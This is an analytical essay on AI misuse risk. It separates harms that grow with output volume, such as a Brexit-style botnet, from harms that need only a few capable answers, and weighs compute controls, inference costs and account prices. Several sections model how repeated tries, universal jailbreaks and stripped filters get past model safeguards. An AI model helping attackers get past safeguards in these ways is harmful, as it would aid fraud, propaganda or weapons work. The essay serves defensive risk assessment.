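# Scale-limited and single-query harms in assessing AI misuse risk

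## What the distinction means and where it comes from

Some harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) need a great deal of output from a model, and others need very little. For example, a political operator who runs a network of fake social media accounts needs tens of thousands of short texts over a few months, because the accounts have to post daily in different voices and answer the real people who reply. Hardly any single post matters, but with half as many, the campaign reaches fewer people and does less damage.

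Now suppose someone wants to break into a company's computer network but is stuck on one hard technical problem, which is how to turn a flaw in the company's software into a working attack. One good solution is enough, and a thousand more would add almost nothing.

The fake accounts cause scale-limited harm, which adds up over many outputs, so producing less means less harm. The break-in is a single-query harm, which takes only a few sufficiently capable answers. The term "single-query" is rarely literal, since real cases involve long sessions with follow-up questions, failed attempts and corrections. The distinction matters for deciding how a developer should release a model, or what a government should do about the chips that models run on. Making output scarce or expensive works against the operator of the fake accounts but may do nothing to stop the intruder.

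### Basic terms

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Developers set these numbers by training the model on enormous collections of text. Inference is the process of running the trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access charge by the million tokens. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips used for both training and inference.

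Training a large model costs far more than running it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt, or about $4 an hour to rent the two chips needed to hold it.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it over the internet, and the developer can log what they ask, refuse some requests and suspend accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented hardware and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. Users may also be able to remove its safeguards. Seger and colleagues noted that deleting one line of code removes the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Openness and size are separate properties.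 The largest open-weight models had around a trillion parameters in April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay in Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter, Interconnects. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Small models, here those under about 30 billion parameters, run on consumer hardware.

A misuse pathway is the full chain of steps from a person's harmful aim to the harm, including the steps that involve no AI. Someone running fake accounts, for example, has to register them, keep the platform from noticing and find an audience. An intruder has to choose a target and, once inside, get away with something of value. Usually one step, called the binding constraint, limits the harm more than the others, and making the other steps easier changes little. People in this debate use "bottleneck" to mean a binding constraint, though they do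 not always say which step they mean.

### From cheap text to one hard problem

The worry about volume came first. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it was concerned that the model could make disinformation campaigns cheaper. Its staff then watched public forums for signs of this and reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that they found people discussing misuse but no evidence of direct misuse. They added that state-level groups are harder to observe.

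A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was more specific about what had been limiting abusers. It said that many applications such as spam and phishing "bottleneck on human beings to write sufficiently high quality text". A model that writes well loosens that constraint. Something else then becomes the main constraint, which could be the price of the text or a step much further along the pathway.

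Early inventories of misuse did not separate pathways by the amount of output they need. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) groups fraud, cheaper disinformation, and code for cyberattacks and weapons under a single heading. This is reasonable for a catalogue of malicious uses, but it does not help readers judge whether rationing use of the model would reduce the harm.

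Seger and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023 in response to the objection that open release is less dangerous than it looks because few people have the skill and compute to run a highly capable model. They replied that running a model at small scale takes little compute. They conceded that very large runs take a lot, but said such runs "may not be required for impactful misuses of a model". Their example was an attacker who needs to find only one critical vulnerability to disrupt critical infrastructure.

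They offered this as conceivable and did not estimate how many inferences it would take to find the vulnerability. That number matters because an attacker who needs only one success may still have to pay for thousands of failures first. Such a pathway is a repeated search whose result the attacker can reuse. The relevant figure is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works.

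In early 2024, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gave numbers for the contrast. It assumes that a bioterrorism attack might require only hundreds of queries to a model. In cybercrime, which already employs thousands of hackers, the threat is cheaper labour, and keeping damages under $100 million might only require keeping harmful queries under 100,000. That works out at $1,000 of damage per query, assuming harm is proportional to output. All of these are working assumptions, and the essay disclaims expertise in biosecurity.

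The same essay explains why "single-query" should not be read literally. Its example is a small team that gets the equivalent of many hours of expert advice through a good deal of back-and-forth, because a model is unlikely to answer a question as broad as how to build a terrible weapon in one go. A footnote raises the possibility that between one and 30 really good answers would be dangerous, and calls this a potential crux. Developers have taken the general worry seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

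Hacking can fall into either category. Seger and colleagues describe it as a matter of one decisive flaw, while Redwood Research describes it as a mass of routine labour. Both can be right, because they are describing different pathways. The label therefore applies to a pathway rather than a whole domain, and an assessor who puts all of "cyber" or "fraud" in one category will get some cases wrong.

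### Why compute looked like a control point

If misuse requires running a model at high volume, and that requires many chips, then a government that can track and restrict chips can restrict misuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains the appeal of regulating chips. They are physical objects, so an owner can exclude others from using them and a regulator can count them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A few companies dominate key steps in making chips. Large installations are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts.

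The argument applies to misuse only if more inference means more impact. The paper argues that it does, because wider deployment takes more compute and will probably have larger effects, good and bad. The paper adds in footnotes that the relationship is not linear, that some inferences or even some users could pose considerably higher risks than others, and that running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. These qualifications allow for single-query harm, and they matter more for assessing misuse than their place in the footnotes suggests, because a regulator who looks for tens of thousands of chips will not notice a few dozen.

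Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could do some of the monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) rates it as likely feasible for them to recognise large inference workloads, and feasible to estimate how much compute these use, partly from data they already collect for billing. They cannot at present verify which model a customer is running without looking into the customer's code or data. They can measure volume, which helps to identify an industrial-scale influence operation but is almost no help in identifying one person seeking help with one problem. They can also rely less than before on seeing large workloads, because operators can spread inference over many machines in different places. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts this among the main constraints on governing inference.

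US export controls are the best-known policy based on compute. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) presents them as a response, at least in part, to misuse, with officials citing threats from "both AI training and inference at scale". The phrase had a narrower use in its 2024 source, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*. There, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, used it to explain the purpose of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, whose sale it was restricting. The announcement lists the threats in a separate paragraph: battlefield uses, a lower barrier to developing cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and surveillance of minorities and dissidents.

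In the legal text, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the bureau justified the memory controls on the grounds that advanced AI and supercomputing could lower the barriers for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. This puts both kinds of harm in one sentence. A state that wants to watch millions of people has to process an enormous amount of data, so a shortage of memory chips plausibly limits mass surveillance. A non-expert who wants help with a weapon needs a few hundred answers from a model. A chip shortage can prevent that help only by delaying the training of a model that can give it. Once the person has access to such a model, the inference needed is too small for any chip export control to prevent.

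In January 2026, the bureau loosened the policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moving exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### Two claims inside "scale is the bottleneck"

People still argue that running costs protect the public, particularly in debates over open-weight models. Lambert made a version of this argument in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company opened to only a few partners. Some commentators feared an open-weight equivalent. Lambert argued that far fewer people could afford to run such a model than could download it. He guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need roughly 100 H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to treat these figures as ground truth.

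"Scale is the bottleneck" combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the cost of inference limits how much an attacker can produce, and the second is that the amount produced limits the harm.

With the fake accounts, the number of posts may well matter even though the cost of generating them does not. Suppose the operator wants 50,000 posts of 30 words each. That is 1.5 million words, or 2,000 times the 750-word prompt that Seger and colleagues priced, and at their 2023 rates it would cost between $4 and $120. This estimate is crude and leaves out the text the model has to read, but an operator who can afford the rest of the campaign can afford a bill of that size, so the cost of inference probably doesn't limit the number of posts.

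In Lambert's example, an attacker paying $10,000 a day has to ration use of the model, but rationing may not reduce the harm much if one day's work yields a single flaw that gives access to thousands of systems. The price can still shut out people who cannot afford even the first day. This barrier to entry also works against single-query harm, for as long as the price stays high. It stops a teenager but would not stop a well-funded criminal group, and Lambert himself expected the best attackers to gain more powerful tools.

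Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in 2024 that if everyone has similar models, institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less, TIME reported. He repeated the argument in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that defenders get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" because they have more compute. The argument has some force in software, where a defender can search the same code first and repair it. But the extra compute helps only if the defender fixes the particular flaw that the attacker would have used, and does so in time. Zuckerberg was more tentative about biological and chemical risk, saying that there are few precedents to go by.

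Extra compute can also improve a single answer instead of producing more answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, letting models generate intermediate steps before they reply has brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks. Answering one hard question can therefore use many tokens, so even a few queries can be expensive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if this kind of spending grows quickly, open-weight models may matter less, because having the weights would no longer be enough to get the best results from them.

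One of the two claims can be true when the other is false, so the assessment tests both for each pathway. It first covers how harm grows with the number of outputs, which simple formulas can describe, and then estimates how much inference is needed for disinformation, fraud, exploit writing, and help with biological and chemical weapons. It then considers falling prices and the spread of open models, either of which can invalidate an estimate within a year or two, and finally the choice of safeguards.

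## Working out how harm grows with the number of outputs

The assessment starts with a graph of a single misuse pathway, with the number of outputs a person gets from the model on the horizontal axis and the expected harm on the vertical axis. The steeper the curve is at the number of outputs attackers get now, the more harm falls when that number is reduced. Few assessors have the data to draw the curve precisely, but they can often tell which of three shapes it has.

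### Three shapes and their formulas

Additive harm is a straight line. If a person produces n outputs, each with a chance p of working, and each success does harm v, then:

expected harm = n × p × v

A fraudster who sends 100,000 messages, fools one recipient in 10,000 and takes $500 from each victim does $5,000 of harm. In practice, each extra message does less harm at high volume, because spam filters start to block the messages and some people receive them twice.

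Risk assessors already use formulas of this kind. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) treat total harm as the number of misuses multiplied by the average harm of each. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split the number of misuses into the number of actors and the attempts each makes per year, and break down the chance of success by the steps of an attack. Both formulas count attacks, but one attack may take five outputs or five million. Harm can therefore add up across attacks without growing in proportion to the number of outputs within each attack.

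In a few-answers pathway, harm depends on whether the best output is good enough to get the person past a hard step:

harm = V if the best of n outputs reaches the quality threshold, otherwise 0

Here V is the harm done by the whole pathway, and its graph against the number of outputs is a step function. A few outputs are enough if the model is sufficiently capable, but otherwise even a million leave the person stuck. A pathway with several hard stages needs a good answer for each, which moves the jump in the graph to the right, perhaps to a few hundred outputs.

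Repeated search lies between the two. Each try fails with chance 1 − p, so n independent tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. This gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

cost per success = c / p

where c is the cost of one try. The second formula holds because a success takes 1/p tries on average. At first the curve is almost straight. With p at 1%, ten tries succeed 9.6% of the time, close to the 10% that simple multiplication gives. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) includes a proof that n × p is an upper limit on the chance of success. The curve then flattens, because someone who already has a working result gains little from a second. An assessor who sees only the early part could easily mistake a repeated search for additive harm.

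| Shape | What determines the harm | Effect of halving the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Number of successes | Harm halves |
| Few answers | Quality of the best output | None, as long as a few outputs remain |
| Repeated search | Whether any try succeeds | At p = 1%, going from 300 tries to 150 lowers the chance from 95% to 78% |

The search formula also assumes that the person can recognise a success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which uses the same formula to study how many problems a model can solve on a fixed budget, calls this assumption a perfect verifier. The assumption is reasonable for attack code, because the person can run it on a test machine to see whether it works, but much less so for laboratory instructions. A novice with 100 different versions cannot tell which one is right without trying them, so the wrong versions are an obstacle.

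### What a 99% safeguard does to each shape

Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts. Of a million scam messages, 10,000 get through, and harm falls by 99% if the sender makes no further attempts. Getting a million messages through would take 100 million attempts, which may or may not be profitable.

In a repeated search, the safeguard multiplies the cost per success by 100. If one try in 50 worked before the safeguard and each try cost $1, a success cost $50 on average. With it, one try in 5,000 works, and a success costs $5,000 on average. This stops attackers who can't spend that much and those who would gain less than that from a success.

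The safeguard changes the few-answers pathway more, because it turns a single request into a repeated search. Someone who needs one answer has a 1% chance of getting it on a single try, but a person with a serious aim will ask again, and another try may cost only pennies. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. At 10 cents a try, the average cost per success is $10.

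A pathway that needs several different answers is easier to protect. If a safeguard blocks 99% of tries and an attacker needs five answers, the chance of getting all five is about 10% with 100 tries at each, and 78% with 300. An assessor can therefore learn little from the 99% figure without also knowing how many successes the pathway needs and how many tries the attacker can make.

### When the tries are not independent

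The 63% and 95% figures are correct only if every try has the same 1% chance, whatever happened before. The test score would be the same if one harmful request in 100 always got through and the other 99 never did. Trying each request once would not distinguish the two cases. Yet 100 tries at one randomly chosen request would raise the chance of success to 63% in the first case and leave it at 1% in the second.

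Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed experiments in which researchers repeatedly tried to jailbreak leading models (get past their safeguards) using 159 harmful prompts. On any single prompt, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially as the number of tries grew, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the prompts, it shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a few prompts succeeded so rarely that they kept failing over a great many tries. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, on which every prompt succeeded within the number of tries allowed.

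If the chance of success per try varies evenly from 0 to 2% across requests, the average is still 1%, but at least one success occurs 57% of the time in 100 tries and 83% of the time in 300. Reaching 95% takes about 1,000 tries, instead of the 300 needed when every request has a 1% chance. Correlated failures thus help the defender, but less than one might hope, and an attacker who can choose among several targets or methods will drop the hard ones. Correlated failures also make testing harder. If the true chance is 0.5%, a tester who makes 100 tries will see no successes about 61% of the time.

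Blocked tries may cost the attacker more than tokens. If each one also costs an account worth b, then:

cost per success = c / p + b × (1 − p) / p

If each try costs 10 cents, each account costs $5 and p is 1%, the cost per success rises from $10 to $505. A hard limit on accounts matters even more. Someone who can pass identity checks only ten times, and loses an account with every blocked try, has less than a 10% chance of success. If the developer waits for ten blocked tries before closing an account, the same person gets 100 tries and the chance returns to 63%.

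Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure this cost in time. In their proposed evaluation, a hired team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer does not actually ban the testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds to their recorded time, using a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account. The results feed into a formula for expected harm:

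risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

An attempt here is a project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The average is over the different amounts of time novices are willing to invest. Safeguards delay the point at which a novice reaches their highest chance of success, but do not lower that chance. For example, a project that needs 100 answers at five a day takes 20 days. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes an extra half-day, the project takes 70 days, and anyone who gives up after two months does not finish.

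Clymer's group concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can set all of them cautiously. They also say that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

Successes can be correlated too, which favours the attacker. A universal jailbreak is a way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Once someone publishes one, p jumps from 1% to nearly 100% for everyone who reads it, so the earlier calculations no longer apply. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the acceptable level after such a jailbreak appeared, which gave the developer time to respond. The delay came from the length of the novices' projects, so a pathway that takes only a few days would leave almost no time.

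### Scale that comes from outside the model

Inference supplies only the n in n × p × v. The harm per success, v, can be very large for reasons unrelated to how much a model produces. A pathogen spreads by itself, so if each infected person infects two others, one release leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection alone. A propagandist with one effective video can pay a platform to show it to a million people, and the reach then depends on the advertising budget.

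A single software exploit can harm many victims because attackers can reuse it. In a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing, the attackers first built a laboratory copy of the vulnerable system and developed their attack there, according to the security company GreyNoise. Once the attack worked, they used hundreds of AI agents to attack real servers and broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

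Work in the laboratory was a repeated search, in which failures used up tokens but alerted nobody. After that, harm was roughly additive, since every further server meant another victim. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an account of the same campaign, describes tools that could process 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds, so the attack on each server was also a small search. Retrying helps if a server was briefly unreachable, but probably not if its owner has already patched it.

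A limit on inference would have had different effects at the two stages. In the laboratory, it could have delayed the first success or made the work too expensive for the attackers. Later, it might have reduced the number of victims, but only if the attackers could not replace the agents with an ordinary script, which becomes easier once a working exploit exists. Blackpoint Cyber found that AI mainly reduced human effort and did not contribute any new technique. An assessor should therefore draw a separate graph for each stage and ask which stage contains the binding constraint.

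Other attackers can supply scale as well. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a software flaw that attracts attackers until the defender patches it. Newcomers arrive at a steady rate, each active attacker draws in more, and attackers leave once they have exploited the flaw. If attackers draw in others faster than they leave, their expected number grows exponentially:

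expected attackers at time t = (a / k) × (e^(kt) − 1)

where a is the rate at which newcomers arrive and k is the net growth rate. With both at 0.1 a day, which is purely illustrative, the formula gives 19 attackers after 30 days and about 400 after 60. In such a case, the harm depends far more on how long the flaw stays open than on how much output the first attacker bought. The paper includes a second version in which interest in the flaw fades with time, so an assessor has to judge which is closer to the case at hand.

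### When defenders also produce more

All of these graphs assume the defender's capabilities stay fixed. But cheaper inference is often available to both sides, and it is not obvious which side gains. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how attacks change when attacker and defender both invest more, and found that the effect can reverse as investment grows.

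One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose that a system contains N flaws and that each side finds them at random, in proportion to its effort. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, with neither number above N, the attacker can expect to hold:

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find the same number of them at random. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 zero-days, which are flaws the defender hasn't found. The expected number is 2.5 when each finds five, but it falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender still has many flaws left to find, and later helps the defender, as few remain.

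The reversal depends on the defender's ability to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in 100 gets through, the same proportion as with the 99% safeguard. If both sides fire ten times as much, ten times as many missiles get through, and the attacker keeps gaining. Similarly, if a filter misses a fixed share of harmful content, the amount it misses grows in proportion to volume.

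The zero-day model leaves out the new flaws that developers add as they change their software. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender. They leave phishing and pathogens for later work, so their result does not cover those cases.

Two papers from 2026 study a continuing flow of new flaws and reach results that appear to conflict. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* finds that if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, while speeding up attackers alone raises it substantially. Cosandal and colleagues find that equal gains can make security worse. They count exploits, not open flaws, and in their model of growing attacker numbers, the expected count stays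 finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than spare patching capacity allows. In their example, patching keeps up but discovery does not. The condition compares rates, so multiplying every rate in the model by the same factor would not affect whether it holds, and the danger comes from AI speeding up some parts of the contest more than others.

That seems likely in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not face. It calls the overall balance uncertain. Even the number of attacks is uncertain, because the recorded rise could reflect better detection as well as help from AI.

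### Counting queries, and classifying whole domains

Counting queries instead of successes is a common error. A user who sends 10,000 queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of producing something usable, can expect 0.1 successes. A user who sends 20 queries, each with a one in four chance, can expect five. A monitor that ranks users by query volume would rank the first user above the second, who is more dangerous.

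The same error occurs with outputs that look alarming in bulk. In 2021, as Anderljung and Hazell recount, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. The list took little computing to produce, but its length doesn't measure how much harm could follow, because anyone using it would still have to make and distribute a toxin. A count of successes should therefore include only attempts that get through the whole pathway.

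Another error is to assume that harm grows with the number of outputs in the same way across a whole domain. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine separate models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. The factor that contributed most to the change in risk varied between models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts raise the chance of detection and need more infrastructure.

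The numbers behind this are weak, however, because most came from language models playing the part of experts. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the models' estimates of quantities, a category that includes the number of attempts, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The study may therefore understate the role of volume, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

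Even within phishing, harm can grow with the number of outputs in very different ways. A criminal who sends the same fake bank message to a million people does additive harm. Another who studies a company's finance director for a week and writes one convincing email needs only a few good outputs. If the email fails, a second attempt on the same director is probably less likely to work, because the first may have alerted the company.

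## Estimating the inference in a disinformation campaign

An operator of fake accounts needs many posts, so limits on inference would reduce the harm if producing those posts took a lot of computing power. Puri, of the US policy research organisation RAND, tested this in January 2026 by simulating several misuse campaigns, all with small models, and estimating the computing power each would need.

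### Past campaigns rebuilt on old chips

To keep the simulated campaigns realistic, Puri based their size on historical cases and gave each quantity a range.

| Campaign | What the models produce | Time allowed | Models profiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of automated accounts (a botnet) tweeting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days | Phi-2, Mistral 7B |
| Spear-phishing of one company's staff | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days | Phi-2, Mistral 7B |
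| Fake nude images for extortion | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days | Stable Diffusion XL and its refiner |
| Live phone call in a cloned voice | One spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Whisper, MMS-TTS |

Puri ran these models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and recorded how much arithmetic and how much memory traffic each output took. The speed a campaign needs is then:

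required speed = total work for all outputs / time allowed

A Monte Carlo simulation accounted for the uncertainty by repeatedly picking a random value from each range and calculating the required speed. Puri took the limits of the middle 95% of results and widened them tenfold in both directions. The extra room at the top allows for work the simulation left out, such as background research on a target or the hidden reasoning some models do before they answer.

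A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could have covered much of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s had more capacity than the upper estimate for any campaign required, and Puri put their price at "mere thousands of dollars on eBay".

By a rough calculation, ten chips are enough for the botnet. In the most demanding case, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens in 15 days, which is about eight tokens a second. At two bytes per parameter, the chips must read 60 gigabytes from memory for every token, or roughly 460 gigabytes a second. Puri's tenfold margin raises that to 4,600 gigabytes a second. One V100 reads about 900 gigabytes a second, so six could handle the load.

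The historical botnet was smaller. It posted about 65,000 times, and at 75 tokens a post, the middle of Puri's range, the output is:

65,000 posts × 75 tokens = 4.9 million tokens

Generating this text over two weeks requires an average of four tokens per second. A single V100 running a 7-billion-parameter model can generate about 64 tokens per second even if it writes only one post at a time, so it would finish in less than a day.

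Puri also considered whether regulators could tighten compute-based rules enough to catch campaigns this small. The paper compares the campaigns with five ordinary academic and business workloads and reports that each workload needs more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt legitimate work.

The paper's figures support only part of this claim. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10^16 operations to write the botnet's posts. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 10^17 to 10^18 operations, enough to write the posts for one to 15 such botnets, and that training a recommendation system takes ten times as many. Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car takes 10^16 to 10^17 operations,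 about the same as the botnet.

The other two workloads are much smaller. Puri gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations for a day's transcription in a 20-seat call centre, and 10^14 to 10^15 for screening a day's email at a company of 1,000 people. The email figure is too low, because 1,000 employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens get 10 million tokens in total, not the 800,000 in the paper. The corrected figure is about 10^16, still less than the botnet needs. The policy argument holds in a weaker form, since a limit that caught the botnet would also catch the protein research and the recommendation system, but not the call centre.

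Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns, but expects such models soon will be, if they are not already. The evidence is fairly strong for short political messages. Puri cites a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models.

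### What the Brexit botnet did

The simulation measures how much computing a campaign needs. The claim that a campaign of that size does harm rests on the historical case. Puri describes the Brexit botnet as "thought to have influenced" a major geopolitical event, and uses it to answer the objection that limits on compute would at least keep campaigns small. If 65,000 posts can sway a referendum, keeping campaigns small would not prevent much harm.

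The figures come from *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News* (Bastos and Mercea, 2019), which reached a more cautious conclusion. Bastos and Mercea collected about 10 million tweets on the referendum from 10 June to 10 July 2016, and identified 13,493 accounts that behaved like bots and vanished after the vote. These accounts had posted 63,797 tweets. Puri dates the campaign to 2017 and says it lasted two weeks, but the study's tweets cover a month, more than half of it after the vote.

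More than half of the accounts (54%) posted only retweets about the referendum. Retweets need no inference, so copying this botnet would probably take fewer than 4.9 million tokens. An operator today might still want original text, because platforms can easily spot identical posts.

The botnet produced under 1% of the messages in the data. It quickly started small and medium-sized chains of retweets, but only five of its chains passed 500 retweets, compared with 237 started by ordinary active users. None of the botnet's chains reached 1,000 retweets, while nearly 100 of the active users' chains did. Bastos and Mercea found no evidence that bots could substantively alter campaign communication, and described the botnet's activity as relatively minor within the overall conversation. They studied activity on Twitter, not voting, so their study neither shows nor rules out that the botnet influenced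 the result.

This weakens Puri's answer to the objection. If the botnet achieved little, that may be because it was too small, and a much larger one might have done real damage. The cost of a larger campaign therefore matters too.

### Pricing the text, then a thousand times more of it

OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, and Puri notes that the comparable GPT-4.1 later cost about one-fifteenth as much, or $8. That is a conservative estimate of the price in December 2026, because writing tweets does not require a leading model. At $8 per million, the botnet's 4.9 million tokens cost $39.

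The model also has to process its prompts. Suppose each prompt contains 1,000 tokens, enough for a persona, some instructions and the conversation the account is joining, and that an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token. Suppose also that the operator discards three drafts for every one used, and that the model generates 500 tokens of hidden reasoning before each draft. These assumptions are all generous.

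| What the bill includes | 65,000 posts | 65 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts only | $39 | $39,000 |
| Posts and prompts | $169 | $169,000 |
| The same, with three discarded drafts per post | $676 | $676,000 |
| The same, with hidden reasoning | $1,716 | $1.7 million |

Processing the prompts costs more than generating the posts, so an assessor who counts only output will underestimate the total several times over. Even on the most wasteful assumptions, the original campaign costs less than a used car. A campaign a thousand times larger would be expensive enough to deter a hobbyist, but a government could easily pay for it. An operator with a 7-billion-parameter model could produce the 65 million posts in two weeks on about 63 V100s. Generating many posts at once would require far fewer, because the chips would read the model's parameters once for the whole batch.

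A campaign that large would be more than six times the size of the whole referendum conversation that Bastos and Mercea collected. If the operator kept the original 13,493 accounts, each would have to post more than 300 times a day. The platform would notice, or readers would stop paying attention, long before inference became unaffordable.

Text used to be a larger share of the cost. Micah Musser's 2023 paper *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* compared paying people to write propaganda with paying them to check a model's drafts. Musser found that a model would start to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, and that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

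The break-even point follows from the same reasoning as cost per success. If checking each draft costs r and a share p of the drafts is usable, each usable post costs r / p. This is cheaper than writing a post by hand, which costs w, when p is greater than r / w. A break-even point of 25% implies that checking a draft costs about a quarter as much as writing a post. The savings were limited because people still had to check the drafts, and an operator who now uses a second model to check them can save more.

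Musser also examined what happens when a model provider monitors its users and closes accounts that produce propaganda. These measures added very little cost for a propagandist who could switch to an open-weight model. Such a propagandist would pay for a closed model only while its better quality was worth the trouble of getting caught.

### What is scarce when text is not

Registering a fake account usually requires receiving a code by text message at a working phone number. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell this service openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

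The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports verification prices tracked over the year to July 2025. A verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The worldwide average for X (formerly Twitter) was $0.10.

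At that price, the Brexit botnet's 13,493 accounts would cost about $1,350, which is still very little but more than the text costs in most versions of the estimate. At the Japanese price, they would cost about $66,500. Raising the price of accounts therefore looks more promising than raising the price of inference, but only if operators cannot buy accounts registered in cheaper countries. On Facebook they can, since a fake account registered in one country can post about another country's elections without most users noticing.

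WhatsApp and Telegram make this harder, because users can see which country an account's phone number comes from. Verifications for these apps are also more expensive, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The rise suggests that influence operations were competing for a limited supply of local accounts, although a 15% increase is unlikely to deter them.

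List prices don't account for failed verifications. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. At $0.26 a try, a 21% success rate raises the cost per account to $1.24. Platforms also remove accounts after registration. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down. Verifying replacements for all of them would cost about $20,000 at the average price, but the new accounts would lack the followers and posting history that made the old ones believable.

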